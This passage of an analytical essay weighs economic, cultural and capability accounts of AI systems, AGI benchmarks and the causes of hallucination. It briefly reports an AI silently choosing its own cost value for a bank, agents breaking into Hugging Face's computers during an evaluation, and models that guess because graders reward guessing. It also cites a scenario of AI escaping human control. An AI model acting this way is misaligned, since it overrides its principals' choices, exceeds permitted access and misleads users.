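Now suppose the bank gives an AI system a goal instead of asking it for a probability. If the goal is to minimise fraud losses and the system takes this literally, *G* is zero and the threshold is 100 per cent, so it refuses every payment that carries any risk, which a manager would soon notice. If the goal is to cut fraud without annoying customers, the system has to choose a value for *G* itself. If it counts only the $2 fee, the threshold is 98 per cent, and it refuses payments that are 95 per cent likely to be legitimate. The bank may never learn that the system made this choice.

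Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, start from goals of this kind. They say economists have mostly treated AI as a tool for production, while developers are building systems that accept very general instructions. One proposed instruction is to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. A person who gives this instruction has said almost nothing about how much risk to take or how to treat suppliers.

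Hadfield and Koh compare this problem to an incomplete contract. A developer can't write a reward that covers everything an AI system might do, just as an employer can't write a contract that covers everything an employee might do. Even if AI systems are optimising something, they write, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". Their premise that AI agents are optimisers is too strong, since reinforcement learning can also produce habits that happened to earn reward. They acknowledge other work that questions whether language models have stable preferences. Either way, the person who set the goal has not worked out the payoffs, so the division of labour in the 2019 model no longer holds.

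People already delegate in this way on a small scale. When Kelsey Piper asked Claude to fix her video game, she judged that a working game was worth having, and Claude chose which file to open and what to change. In Salvaggio's imagined budget program, the wrong number is a mistake about payoffs, and nobody exercised the judgment that the economic claim assigns to people.

### What the economists kept and what they changed

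Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb have revised their account as AI has changed. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025), named after Steve Jobs's description of the computer, divides judgment in two. Payoff judgment, the kind in their earlier account, is knowing which action suits a given state. Opportunity judgment is noticing that there is something to improve. Both are distinct from implementation skill, the ability to carry out the improvement.

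In the simplest version, a worker finds an opportunity with probability γ. If she finds one, she gains *M* and may look for another. The process ends when she finds none, so its value is

V = γ(M + V), or V = γM / (1 − γ)

Suppose a tool raises *M* from 1 to 1.5. A worker with γ = 0.5 goes from 1 to 1.5, while one with γ = 0.8 goes from 4 to 6, so the better judge of opportunities gains four times as much. Payoff judgment need not have this effect, because people make less effort when they have a tool and may succeed less often.

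Some workplace evidence fits the model. Agrawal and colleagues cite studies in which less productive call-centre staff and less experienced programmers gained most from AI, as expected if AI replaced implementation skill. In a university debating competition, AI improved the clarity of weaker speakers' arguments and helped stronger speakers with refutation and credibility. In Kenya, AI business advice did not help the lowest-performing firms. The debating study did not measure judgment separately, so reading it as evidence about judgment is an interpretation. These tools gave suggestions to people who then decided what to do, so their success is little evidence about delegated work.

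The paper's treatment of full automation is more relevant to agents. Agrawal and his co-authors argue that automation requires someone to specify the judgment before the task begins, and that a system with fixed judgment misses some opportunities a person would notice. These small losses compound. Let γ be the chance of finding a further improvement. If γ is 80 per cent for a person and 72 per cent for the automated system, then γ / (1 − γ) falls from 4 to 2.57. To make up for this, the system would have to gain 56 per cent more from each improvement. The paper concludes that better tools may reduce full automation, because they make a flexible person with a tool more valuable.

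That conclusion depends on the system's judgment staying fixed while the tools improve. If the same progress also brings the system's 72 per cent closer to 80, automation could become more attractive instead. The gap is not a permanent feature of software, but the models that Everitt and colleagues tested in 2025 often failed to gather information they could have gathered, which suggests that it was real then. An agent that reads an error message and tries a different repair is choosing its steps as it works, even though its weights are fixed.

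Two months later, *Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) went much further and modelled AI as an autonomous worker. In the model, questions lie on a line from 0 to 1, and only the answer at the midpoint is known. Routine workers extrapolate from that answer, and at a distance *d* from the midpoint their answers are worth 1 − d/q, where a larger *q* means that precision matters less. Beyond the distance *q*, they do better to give no answer. Geniuses create the knowledge they need, and their answers are worth 1 − ηd², where η measures how much harder this becomes with distance. AI geniuses work in the same way but may be less efficient, with a higher η.

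Suppose that *q* is 0.4, and that η is 2 for human geniuses and 3 for AI. At a distance of 0.3, a routine worker's answer is worth 0.25, the AI's 0.73 and the human genius's 0.82. At 0.5, the routine worker gives no answer, the AI's answer is worth 0.25 and the human genius's is worth 0.50. Human geniuses are scarce, so a manager sends them the most distant questions, where their lead over AI is greatest, and gives the rest to AI.

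In the long run, AI displaces every routine worker if its η is no higher than 1/*q*². The model assumes that *q* is below 0.5, so this limit is always above 4. An AI that could give a useful answer to every question on the line would need an η below 4, so it would displace all the routine workers. This result follows from the model's assumptions, including an effectively unlimited supply of AI, and is not a forecast.

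*Genius on Demand* keeps the threshold from the earlier work, so a routine worker still acts only when uncertainty is low enough. It takes the payoffs as given, and a manager still decides who answers which questions. But the AI no longer gives a probability to a person who makes the decision. Agrawal and colleagues say that treating AI as an independent replacement may miss its most promising uses, and they recommend studying how people and AI work together. They keep the older picture but no longer treat it as the only one.

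Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, give a different reason why people would remain valuable. They consider jobs in which the quality of the result is the product of the quality of each task, so one badly done task spoils the whole result. Suppose a worker divides nine hours equally among three tasks, and the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it. The quality of the result is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. If a machine does one task at a quality of 3, the worker can spend 4.5 hours on each of the other two, and the quality of the result rises to 4.5 × 4.5 × 3 = 60.75. Even if the machine does its task worse than the worker did, at a quality of 2, the quality of the result rises to 40.5.

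Labour income can therefore rise when a firm automates part of a job. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that common measures of exposure to AI, which add up the risk task by task, overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another in this way. The remaining bottlenecks may include judgment or anything else the machine can't do. The worker's advantage disappears if the machine can do all three tasks well.

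### Agents as buyers and sellers

Hadfield and Koh ask what happens when AI systems take part in markets. An AI shopper could compare far more offers than a person, which should increase competition, but it may misunderstand what its owner wants. These errors do little harm to the market as a whole if each buyer is small and the errors are independent and cancel out. But if many shoppers rely on systems with the same bias towards one marketplace, prices will reflect that bias as well as what people want.

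An AI agent's ability to search many options easily may not make up for a poor understanding of the person it represents. In one model that Hadfield and Koh describe, AI copies of people search for partners among an infinite number of other copies. When compatibility depends on enough characteristics, even small errors in the copies mean a person would do better to meet just two people face to face.

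Sellers raise a different problem, because in repeated pricing games independent learning algorithms have kept prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Hadfield and Koh also cite evidence from German petrol stations after algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017. One explanation is that the algorithms explore too little. An algorithm that abandons a price cut after earning less for a while never learns that competing would have been more profitable. This evidence shows why counting a system's predictions can miss its effect on a market, which comes from the prices it sets and how its rivals respond. Pricing algorithms are much simpler than language models, however, so the evidence does not show that today's agents will behave the same way.

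Most of their chapter consists of possibilities and open questions, and the evidence they had on language models was mixed. Some studies found choices that looked like textbook rationality, while others found that models did barely better than guessing on problems about maximising profit. Those tests used models from 2024 and earlier, so the results are a poor guide to what current systems can do.

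### AI as a cultural technology

In a 2025 article in Science, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue that large models are cultural and social technologies, which let people use information that other people have accumulated. They reject the question of whether the models are intelligent agents. Writing, print and libraries are earlier examples of such technologies. Markets and bureaucracies are too, and they reduce more information than anyone could absorb to something simple enough to act on. When a tin mine closes, for instance, the price of tin rises and manufacturers use less of it, whether or not they have heard about the mine. On this account, a language model similarly gives its users an imperfect summary of human writing.

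If AI is a cultural technology, its main effects should resemble those of earlier ones. It should change who has access to knowledge, who controls it and who is paid for producing it, and it may make people's writing more uniform or more varied. Some evidence about models fits this view well. The chess models that outplayed everyone in their training data did so by pooling the choices of many weak players. Even rational-looking choices may have a cultural source, since, as Hadfield and Koh point out, language models have been trained on economics textbooks.

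The "cultural technology" account fits less well where the information does not come from other people. DeepSeek's R1-Zero started from a model trained on human text, then improved at mathematics by learning from its own checked solutions. As developers add more training of this kind, "information that other people have accumulated" describes a smaller share of what the systems have learned.

People who see these systems as agents have a stronger objection: a library does not act, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's computers. Defenders could answer that the comparison also includes bureaucracies, which do act. A tax office investigates people, makes decisions about them and sometimes pursues its targets at the expense of its purpose. But this answer gives up the contrast between a social technology and an agent, because if a bureaucracy can be both, so can an AI system. Farrell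 and his co-authors are persuasive about where much of a model's knowledge comes from and how the model may affect a culture, but they do not establish whether a system built on it pursues goals.

### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI with electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. The essay distinguishes between improving AI methods, developing useful products, and the slower process of people and institutions adopting those products. Factories, for example, took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades too, and more and more human work to consist of specifying what AI systems should do and supervising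 them.

Agrawal and colleagues cite research showing that AT&T took nearly a century to automate telephone switching fully, and that cash machines led banks to employ more people in their branches. Agrawal and Gans expect similar friction with very capable AI. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2026), they say that an AI's solution can be persuasive on paper and still fail in production because of poor data, governance or human factors. Firms will therefore need pilots and audits to find out what works, and they may be able to test only a few proposals at a time, however many look promising.

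Agents might reduce some of the technical delays in adoption while leaving the legal and organisational ones much as they were. Electric motors were of limited use until owners rearranged their factories, but OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, used a web browser by typing and clicking as a person would. A firm could give such a system an employee's task without rebuilding the firm's software. It would still have to decide who checks the work and who pays for mistakes. Air Canada, for example, had to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed.

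Slow adoption also does not prevent harm that occurs before adoption. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an evaluation, so the damage did not depend on how many businesses had bought the agents. An AI company can also use its own systems for research as soon as they work, before other businesses adopt them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the break-in calls for ordinary security measures, such as tighter limits on access and better monitoring. That is a reasonable response to one incident, but it is less reassuring if the systems get better at defeating these measures faster than companies improve them.

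Later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor clarified the scope of their claim in a joint article with the *AI 2027* forecasters, whose scenario describes AI rapidly escaping human control. The two groups agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until a much more general system arrived, and that such a system would not be normal if companies built and deployed it soon. They still disagree about how likely that is and how soon it could happen. Evidence of slow adoption can support Narayanan and Kapoor's account of present systems, but it cannot show how general the next ones will be.

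## Is general intelligence a better description of what these systems have?

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the *AI 2027* forecasters that a much more general system might not be a normal technology. Some researchers think such a system, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), already exists. Whether a language model counts as AGI depends a good deal on the definition. Some definitions are based on the range of things a system does well, some on how it compares with people on each ability, and some on how efficiently it learns something new.

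### Breadth, profile and efficiency

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in Nature, argue that large language models have general intelligence. They define it as enough breadth and depth of cognitive ability, meaning competence in many fields, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and strong performance within them. They set no exact threshold for "enough" and rely on clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego summarises their method as sorting the evidence into three tiers, from adequate conversation, through expert work such as gold-medal mathematics and doctoral-level problems in several fields, to revolutionary discovery. Chen and colleagues do not require machines to reach the highest tier, because few people could.

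*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets a more detailed standard. It defines an AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its ten abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of research into how people's scores on different tests correlate. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system that scores 100 counts as AGI.

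| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, notes that fixing the ten abilities in advance prevents a system from passing by excelling at a favourable few. It also notes that covering ten abilities is different from coping with unfamiliar conditions. Another weakness is that the total is a sum, so strengths make up for gaps. A system with full marks on nine abilities and no capacity to store new memories would score 90, even though it would learn nothing from a year in a job.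 GPT-5 would score zero if Hendrycks and colleagues multiplied the scores, as Gans and Goldfarb do with the tasks in a job.

François Chollet, who devised the ARC series of tests, rejects skill as the measure altogether. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he argues that enough practice or built-in knowledge can produce high skill in a system that could do nothing else. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill over a range of tasks. In simplified form, it is the average over those tasks of

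(skill reached × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

where priors are what the system knows at the start, and generalisation difficulty is how far the task departs from what it has already met. Suppose two systems with priors of 10 units reach the same skill at the same new game, one after 10 units of practice and the other after 90. The denominators are 20 and 100, so the faster learner is five times as intelligent on this game.

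Chen and colleagues disagree. They say a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who took a single year. Chollet could accept this, because he regards skill at chess as a product of intelligence. The example shows that skill and learning efficiency differ, but not which one we should call intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, takes the sensible middle position that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but probably not all of it. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Elisa Freschi objects that a child learns to speak from a tiny fraction of the language a model needs. Freschi's objection counts heavily against language models on Chollet's definition, but hardly at all on Chen's.

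### Hard problems and open problems

The strongest evidence of depth is in mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of problems that can take a specialist hours or days. The best score when it launched in July 2025 was about 5 per cent. GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38 per cent, and in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6 per cent, according to the Chinese technology site QbitAI.

The first and last scores in that series are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI, the research group that runs the test, released a corrected version in June 2026 after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* now lists 43 problems, two of them public, so 97.6 per cent corresponds to 40 of the 41 private ones. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to many of the problems, but there is no sign that this access helped GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch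 AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that it solved 25 per cent of the Tier 4 problems OpenAI could see and 55 per cent of those it could not.

Testing models on open problems avoids the worry about leaked answers, because nobody has solved the problems yet. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were unsolved in August 2026. To solve one, a model has to prove or disprove it in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. They gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. One of the models, Astra, solved two conjectures, and the other four solved none.

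Adamczewski and Bloom designed the test partly to answer Terence Tao's complaint that companies announce successes but not failures, which makes it impossible to calculate a success rate. Their test gives a rate of two out of 68. They also made less systematic attempts with bigger budgets, which brought Astra's total to five at a cost of over $220,000. One of these disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1931 about sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The powers of two have this property, but so does the set 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest member is smaller than the 8 in 1, 2, 4, 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest member of a set of *n* such numbers could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra showed that, for suitable large sets, it can fall below any fraction.

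By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to the benchmark's page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. The total includes solutions by anyone at any cost, so it can't be compared as a success rate with the two problems solved in the fixed-budget run.

A new proof may consist of known techniques in a new arrangement, and Adamczewski and Bloom warn that experts need time to tell whether it does. Their test also covers only solving problems, and many mathematicians consider finding them harder. This limits what the results show about breadth within mathematics, let alone outside it. Still, a system that disproves a conjecture that had been open for 95 years has more than superficial ability in the field.

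### Model or harness?

ARC-AGI-3 is the test closest to Chollet's definition. It consists of small puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with a human baseline. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent in July (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). In September, Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9 per cent in a harness that uses OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's context.

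OpenAI had complained in July that the generic harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The model could see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest moves too. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had long histories summarised, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

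ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results at six levels of reasoning effort. Scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness and from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent in the provider's harness, where the 96.7 came with reasoning effort set to none. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* emphasises the harness's effect with some justification, but its title goes too far. Many reports had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the Standard harness. Replacing Sol with Astra in that harness accounts for 54.9 points of the 92.1-point difference, and moving Astra to the provider's harness accounts for the other 37.2. The provider's harness preserved and condensed what Astra had produced, and did not contain solutions to the games.

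A harness can contain much more. For its own entry on the *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, ARC Prize built as much human intelligence as possible into the software. The entry scored 95.3 per cent on the public games in April 2026. Such a result mostly reflects the work of the people who wrote the harness. Measuring how much a model contributes requires holding the harness fixed while changing the model, and checking what knowledge of the task the harness supplies.

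ARC Prize defends its Standard harness by arguing that a future AGI should be able to decide for itself which notes to keep. That is reasonable to test, but a person who forgot their plans after every move would also do badly, and nobody would call the result a purer measure of that person's intelligence. Astra scored 62.7 per cent when it had to rely on the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9 per cent when its reasoning was preserved. Both scores measure a model in a harness, and general capability, like agency, belongs primarily to that combination.

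The human comparison also needs care because the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among players who completed it, which excludes people who gave up. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games. Astra, in its provider's harness, used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating people from AI, but says it did not.

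Under Chollet's definition, though, the actions a model takes in the test are only part of its experience. Training a model on thousands of similar games would reduce the number of actions it needs, but that practice would also count in the denominator. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes targeted training as a plausible reason for the July jump, which Anthropic has not explained. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI.

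Other companies have since caught up, and the test can no longer distinguish the best systems. ARC Prize's *Results* for November 2026 list 100 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. These scores are best compared with Astra's 99.9, since nothing shows that the models achieved them in the Standard harness.

### Systems built to pass

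Salvaggio (2026) argues in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* that results like these cannot establish intelligence. Competent language is evidence of thought in a person because thought usually produces it. But engineers built language models to produce the same signs, so he considers it circular to judge the models by them. The philosopher Tim Maudlin argues similarly in the Daily Nous discussion that a glance is normally enough to recognise fruit in a shop, but not if you know that people have been making convincing imitations.

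This is a good objection to judging a chatbot by its conversation, but it is much weaker against a Lean proof. A proof that only looks right fails the checker, so one that passes is a real proof, whatever produced it. Salvaggio accepts this for code, saying that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that codes. He is more worried about tasks such as consoling a lonely person or writing about police violence, where the words are supposed to convey someone's presence or experience. His objection remains strong for those tasks, which have no checker.

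Training for a kind of test isn't always circular, either. Students practise on old exam papers, and examiners respond by setting new questions. The Erdős conjectures were new in this sense, because no solution existed to practise on. Salvaggio can still say that solving them is not intelligence, since he describes intelligence as an inner state that makes discernment possible, while Chen and colleagues mean an ability. A test of ability doesn't refute a claim about inner states, so the two sides would need a different kind of evidence to settle that claim.

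Maudlin's other example is a giant look-up table that lists a good reply to every possible input. It would pass any typed test without being at all intelligent, so he concludes that good outputs are never enough for intelligence. This is right as a point about definitions, but existing systems cannot work like the table, which would be impossibly large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a table covering every input of 20 tokens would need about 10⁹⁴ entries, and the visible universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin answers that language models only show how small an unintelligent system with good outputs can be, but this assumes that they are unintelligent. His argument is stronger when he says that we should consider how a system works as well as what it does.

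### Uneven ability

A different objection is that current systems' abilities are too uneven to be called general. GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories. Those scores are more than a year old, but newer models are uneven too. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that in September 2026 Astra led in mathematics, with 170 on Epoch's scale, but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, with 164 to Fable's 167. The gaps between a smaller model's scores can be very large. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, scored 96.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, 81.7 on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55 on ARC-AGI-3.

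Chen and colleagues reply that no person can do everything either. One commenter on Daily Nous compares the gaps to neurological conditions, since someone who can no longer form lasting memories has a serious deficit but may still be generally intelligent. Gaps also shrink, as the one on ARC-AGI-3 did within months. These are fair replies to anyone who demands similar ability across all tasks before using the word "general".

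People often infer that someone who is brilliant at one kind of reasoning will probably be competent at others. The inference is reasonable for humans because their test scores tend to rise and fall together. Psychologists found that pattern by testing people, though, and it may not hold for machines. Someone who saw only Inkling's first two scores would have predicted the third very badly. A profile like Hendrycks's is therefore more useful for deciding what to trust a system with than a verdict on whether it is an AGI.

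Critics also complained that the Nature commentary shifts its standard. It begins with a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, then sets aside embodiment and autonomy. Daniel Story points out that an alien who could only talk by radio might be intelligent and still fail the opening definition. Will Conner suggests that general intelligence may require forming new goals in new situations. Chen and colleagues answer that an oracle that spoke only when questioned could be intelligent. Conner rightly finds this too quick, because the question was whether such an oracle would be generally intelligent. But part of Conner's requirement can now be tested. In ARC-AGI-3, nobody tells the model the goal, and Astra worked it out, although a person still had to start the run.

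### What a high score can refute

A system trained only to predict expert moves and one trained only on rewards for winning could score the same on new games, although the objective claim is true only of the first. A capability score describes what a system can do, while the technical claims in the prediction framing concern how it learned to do it and how it works. "General intelligence" could therefore correctly describe a system that is also, in some sense, a predictor.

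A high score can refute a claim of impossibility. The Erdős results, for example, disprove the claim that a system which outputs one token at a time can never solve an open mathematical problem. They don't prove that prediction alone would have been enough. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, so the model's success can't show that human text doesn't limit the abilities of a model trained only to predict it.

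A total score is not enough to show how a system solves a task. Chen and colleagues say that having a world model requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. Some accurate predictors fail to meet even that modest standard, such as the taxi networks that failed when Vafa and colleagues introduced detours. Astra's records from ARC-AGI-3 are more encouraging. It invented a compact notation for the positions of objects and the effects of each control, and used it to plan several moves ahead. In another harness, where it could run code, it wrote one program to model the moving patrols in a maze game and another to check its predictions against what it observed. A score of 99.9 per cent could in principle come from habits that happened to work. The notes and programs are better evidence, because they show that Astra built an explicit model of a game it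 had just encountered.

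## Which failures point to a predictor and which to an optimiser?

A good predictor of experts and a good optimiser of results would often produce the same correct answer, but their mistakes should differ. A system shaped by prediction should fail when the right answer is unlikely text, even if the task is easy, while one shaped by reward should fail when something other than the intended work earns a high score. Either description is useful to the extent that it lets us predict where a system will fail.

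### Errors that follow the frequency of text

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) made forecasts of this kind and tested them. They reasoned from how language models developed, as biologists do with birds. Clark's nutcrackers, which bury thousands of seeds and have to find them months later, do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which rely much less on buried seeds. Because language models developed by predicting internet text, McCoy and colleagues expected them to do better on common tasks than on equally difficult rare ones, and better when the correct answer was a likely piece of text.

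One of their tests used shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one. It also did better with a shift of 13, which is over 100 times more common in internet text than a shift of 12. It correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13, but when the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." GPT-4 could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the wrong answer with 7/5 and 31.

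The wrong answer to the cipher is fluent English, as we would expect if GPT-4 combined a rough decoding with its knowledge of what people usually write. Suppose the decoding favours the right word over a wrong one by 20 to 1. If both words are equally common in that context, the right one gets a probability of 20/21, or 95 per cent. If the wrong word is 50 times as common, the right one gets 20/70, or 29 per cent. Using word frequency reduces the loss on ordinary text, but it makes answers less accurate in a task where frequency has no bearing on the answer.

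Training for reasoning weakened the effects of prediction in a preview of o1 but did not remove them. OpenAI had trained the model by reinforcement learning to reason before answering, and McCoy and colleagues later ran some of the tests on it. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), they report that its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely answers to 92 per cent for the most likely. It had much less trouble with rare tasks. It scored 100 per cent when forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9 per cent when using the second letters, though it used far more reasoning tokens on the second task. To check whether such tasks were too easy, they made the sorting task harder by using only words that began with "i". The model then did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order.

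*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) also used shift ciphers. GPT-4o was equally accurate on the first three characters of its answers only for English words with a shift of three. This is a standard textbook example, which suggests that GPT-4o had memorised it. In other cases, models usually became less accurate from the first character to the third. The paper attributes this decline to a pull towards likely tokens, but a model that lost its place in the message would show the same decline. McCoy and colleagues' comparison is stronger evidence of that pull because they varied the probability of the answer within a single task.

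### Riddles with the catch removed

In a well-known riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash, and a surgeon says, "I can't operate on him, he's my son." The surgeon is the boy's mother. If someone rewrites the riddle to state that the surgeon is the boy's father, a model that still answers "his mother" is answering the familiar riddle instead of the one in the prompt.

*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine models on genuine riddles and on altered versions that look like riddles but call for a literal answer. Average accuracy was 84.9 per cent on the genuine riddles and 50.7 per cent on the altered ones. A model that could recall a riddle nearly word for word was more likely to solve it and less likely to solve its altered version. We would expect this pattern if the models were retrieving answers from memory. Differences in clarity between riddles do not easily explain it, because a clearer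 riddle should have made both versions easier.

A test like this is fair only if the altered question has one reasonable reading. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) describes the precaution of rewriting open questions to ask for a specific kind of answer, such as a choice between two options, and then checking models' responses for signs of ambiguity.

The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) was also about what a test measures. Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple found that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi once they became large enough. Alex Lawsen replied that some of these failures came from the test. A tower of *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 discs take 32,767, more than the models had room to write out. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Lawsen's reply does not cover another finding, that Claude 3.7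 Sonnet could solve a Hanoi puzzle of 31 moves but not a river crossing of 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that river crossings of that size are rare online. That fits the description of the model as a predictor, but Hanoi also follows a simpler rule, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how often each puzzle appears online.

### Why models invent facts

Hallucinations are plausible falsehoods that a model presents as fact. When someone asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining creates such errors and that the usual way of grading models preserves them.

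Their argument about pretraining connects writing statements with judging them. Let *V* be the set of valid statements and *E* the set of plausible errors, with |V| and |E| the number in each. Take a mixture that is half valid statements from the training text and half random errors, and use the model to sort it. A statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Kalai and colleagues prove that

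err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here *err* is the probability that the model generates an error, and *err_iiv* is the share of the mixture it sorts wrongly (*iiv* stands for "is it valid"). The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their true total probability.

The proof adds the probability of errors above the threshold of 1/|E| to the probability of errors below it. Suppose the model wrongly accepts a share *f* of the errors. Each has a probability above 1/|E|, so together they have a probability of at least *f*. Suppose it also wrongly rejects valid statements that make up a share *m* of the training text. If the model is calibrated, it gives a total probability of about *m* to everything below the threshold. Valid statements account for at most |V|/|E| of this, since none of those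 below the threshold has a probability above 1/|E|, and errors account for the rest. The probability of generating an error is therefore at least *f* + *m*, minus |V|/|E| and the calibration error. Because each half of the mixture counts equally, *f* + *m* is twice the share that the model sorts wrongly.

For birthdays, each person has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term is about 0.005. If a model sorts 10 per cent of the mixture wrongly and δ is 0.01, it must generate errors at least 18 per cent of the time.

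Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has never read. If 20 per cent of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20 per cent of birthday facts. They rely on Alan Turing's estimate that the share of a sample seen only once is roughly the chance that the next item will be new. The exact bound subtracts (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* for a training set of *N* examples, which is 12 percentage points for a million examples and 1.5 for a hundred million. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gave an earlier version of the argument, without prompts or "I don't know" responses. *Innovation* (2026) notes that one of the earlier bounds becomes vacuous when the training corpus is too large relative to the number of unseen statements, though a further assumption avoids this.

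The proof applies to any model fitted to the distribution of text, whether or not it writes one token at a time. Hallucination therefore results from the training objective and has little to do with token-by-token generation. It is not inevitable in a finished system, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out. A program that looked up answers to a fixed list of questions and said "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate, but it would be a very poor predictor of text.

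Post-training could teach models to abstain, but most tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks used this all-or-nothing grading. They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering is worthwhile only if the model is more than 90 per cent likely to be right.

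A later version in Nature, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), states the argument about grading in its title. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, and it is convenient for developers to blame public benchmarks rather than the training rewards they choose themselves. The argument also shows only what all-or-nothing grading favours, not how much of any model's hallucination such grading caused.

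Models differ in how readily they abstain. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* gave 57 models the names of invented microbes and explicitly allowed them to answer "NA" for unknown species. GPT-5-nano made up an answer 0.5 per cent of the time, GPT-5 2.5 per cent and Llama-3.2-3B 92 per cent. A model that always answered "NA" would have had a perfect score, so a low rate does not show that a model can tell which questions it can answer correctly. But the rates vary far too much for hallucination to be a fixed consequence of learning by prediction.

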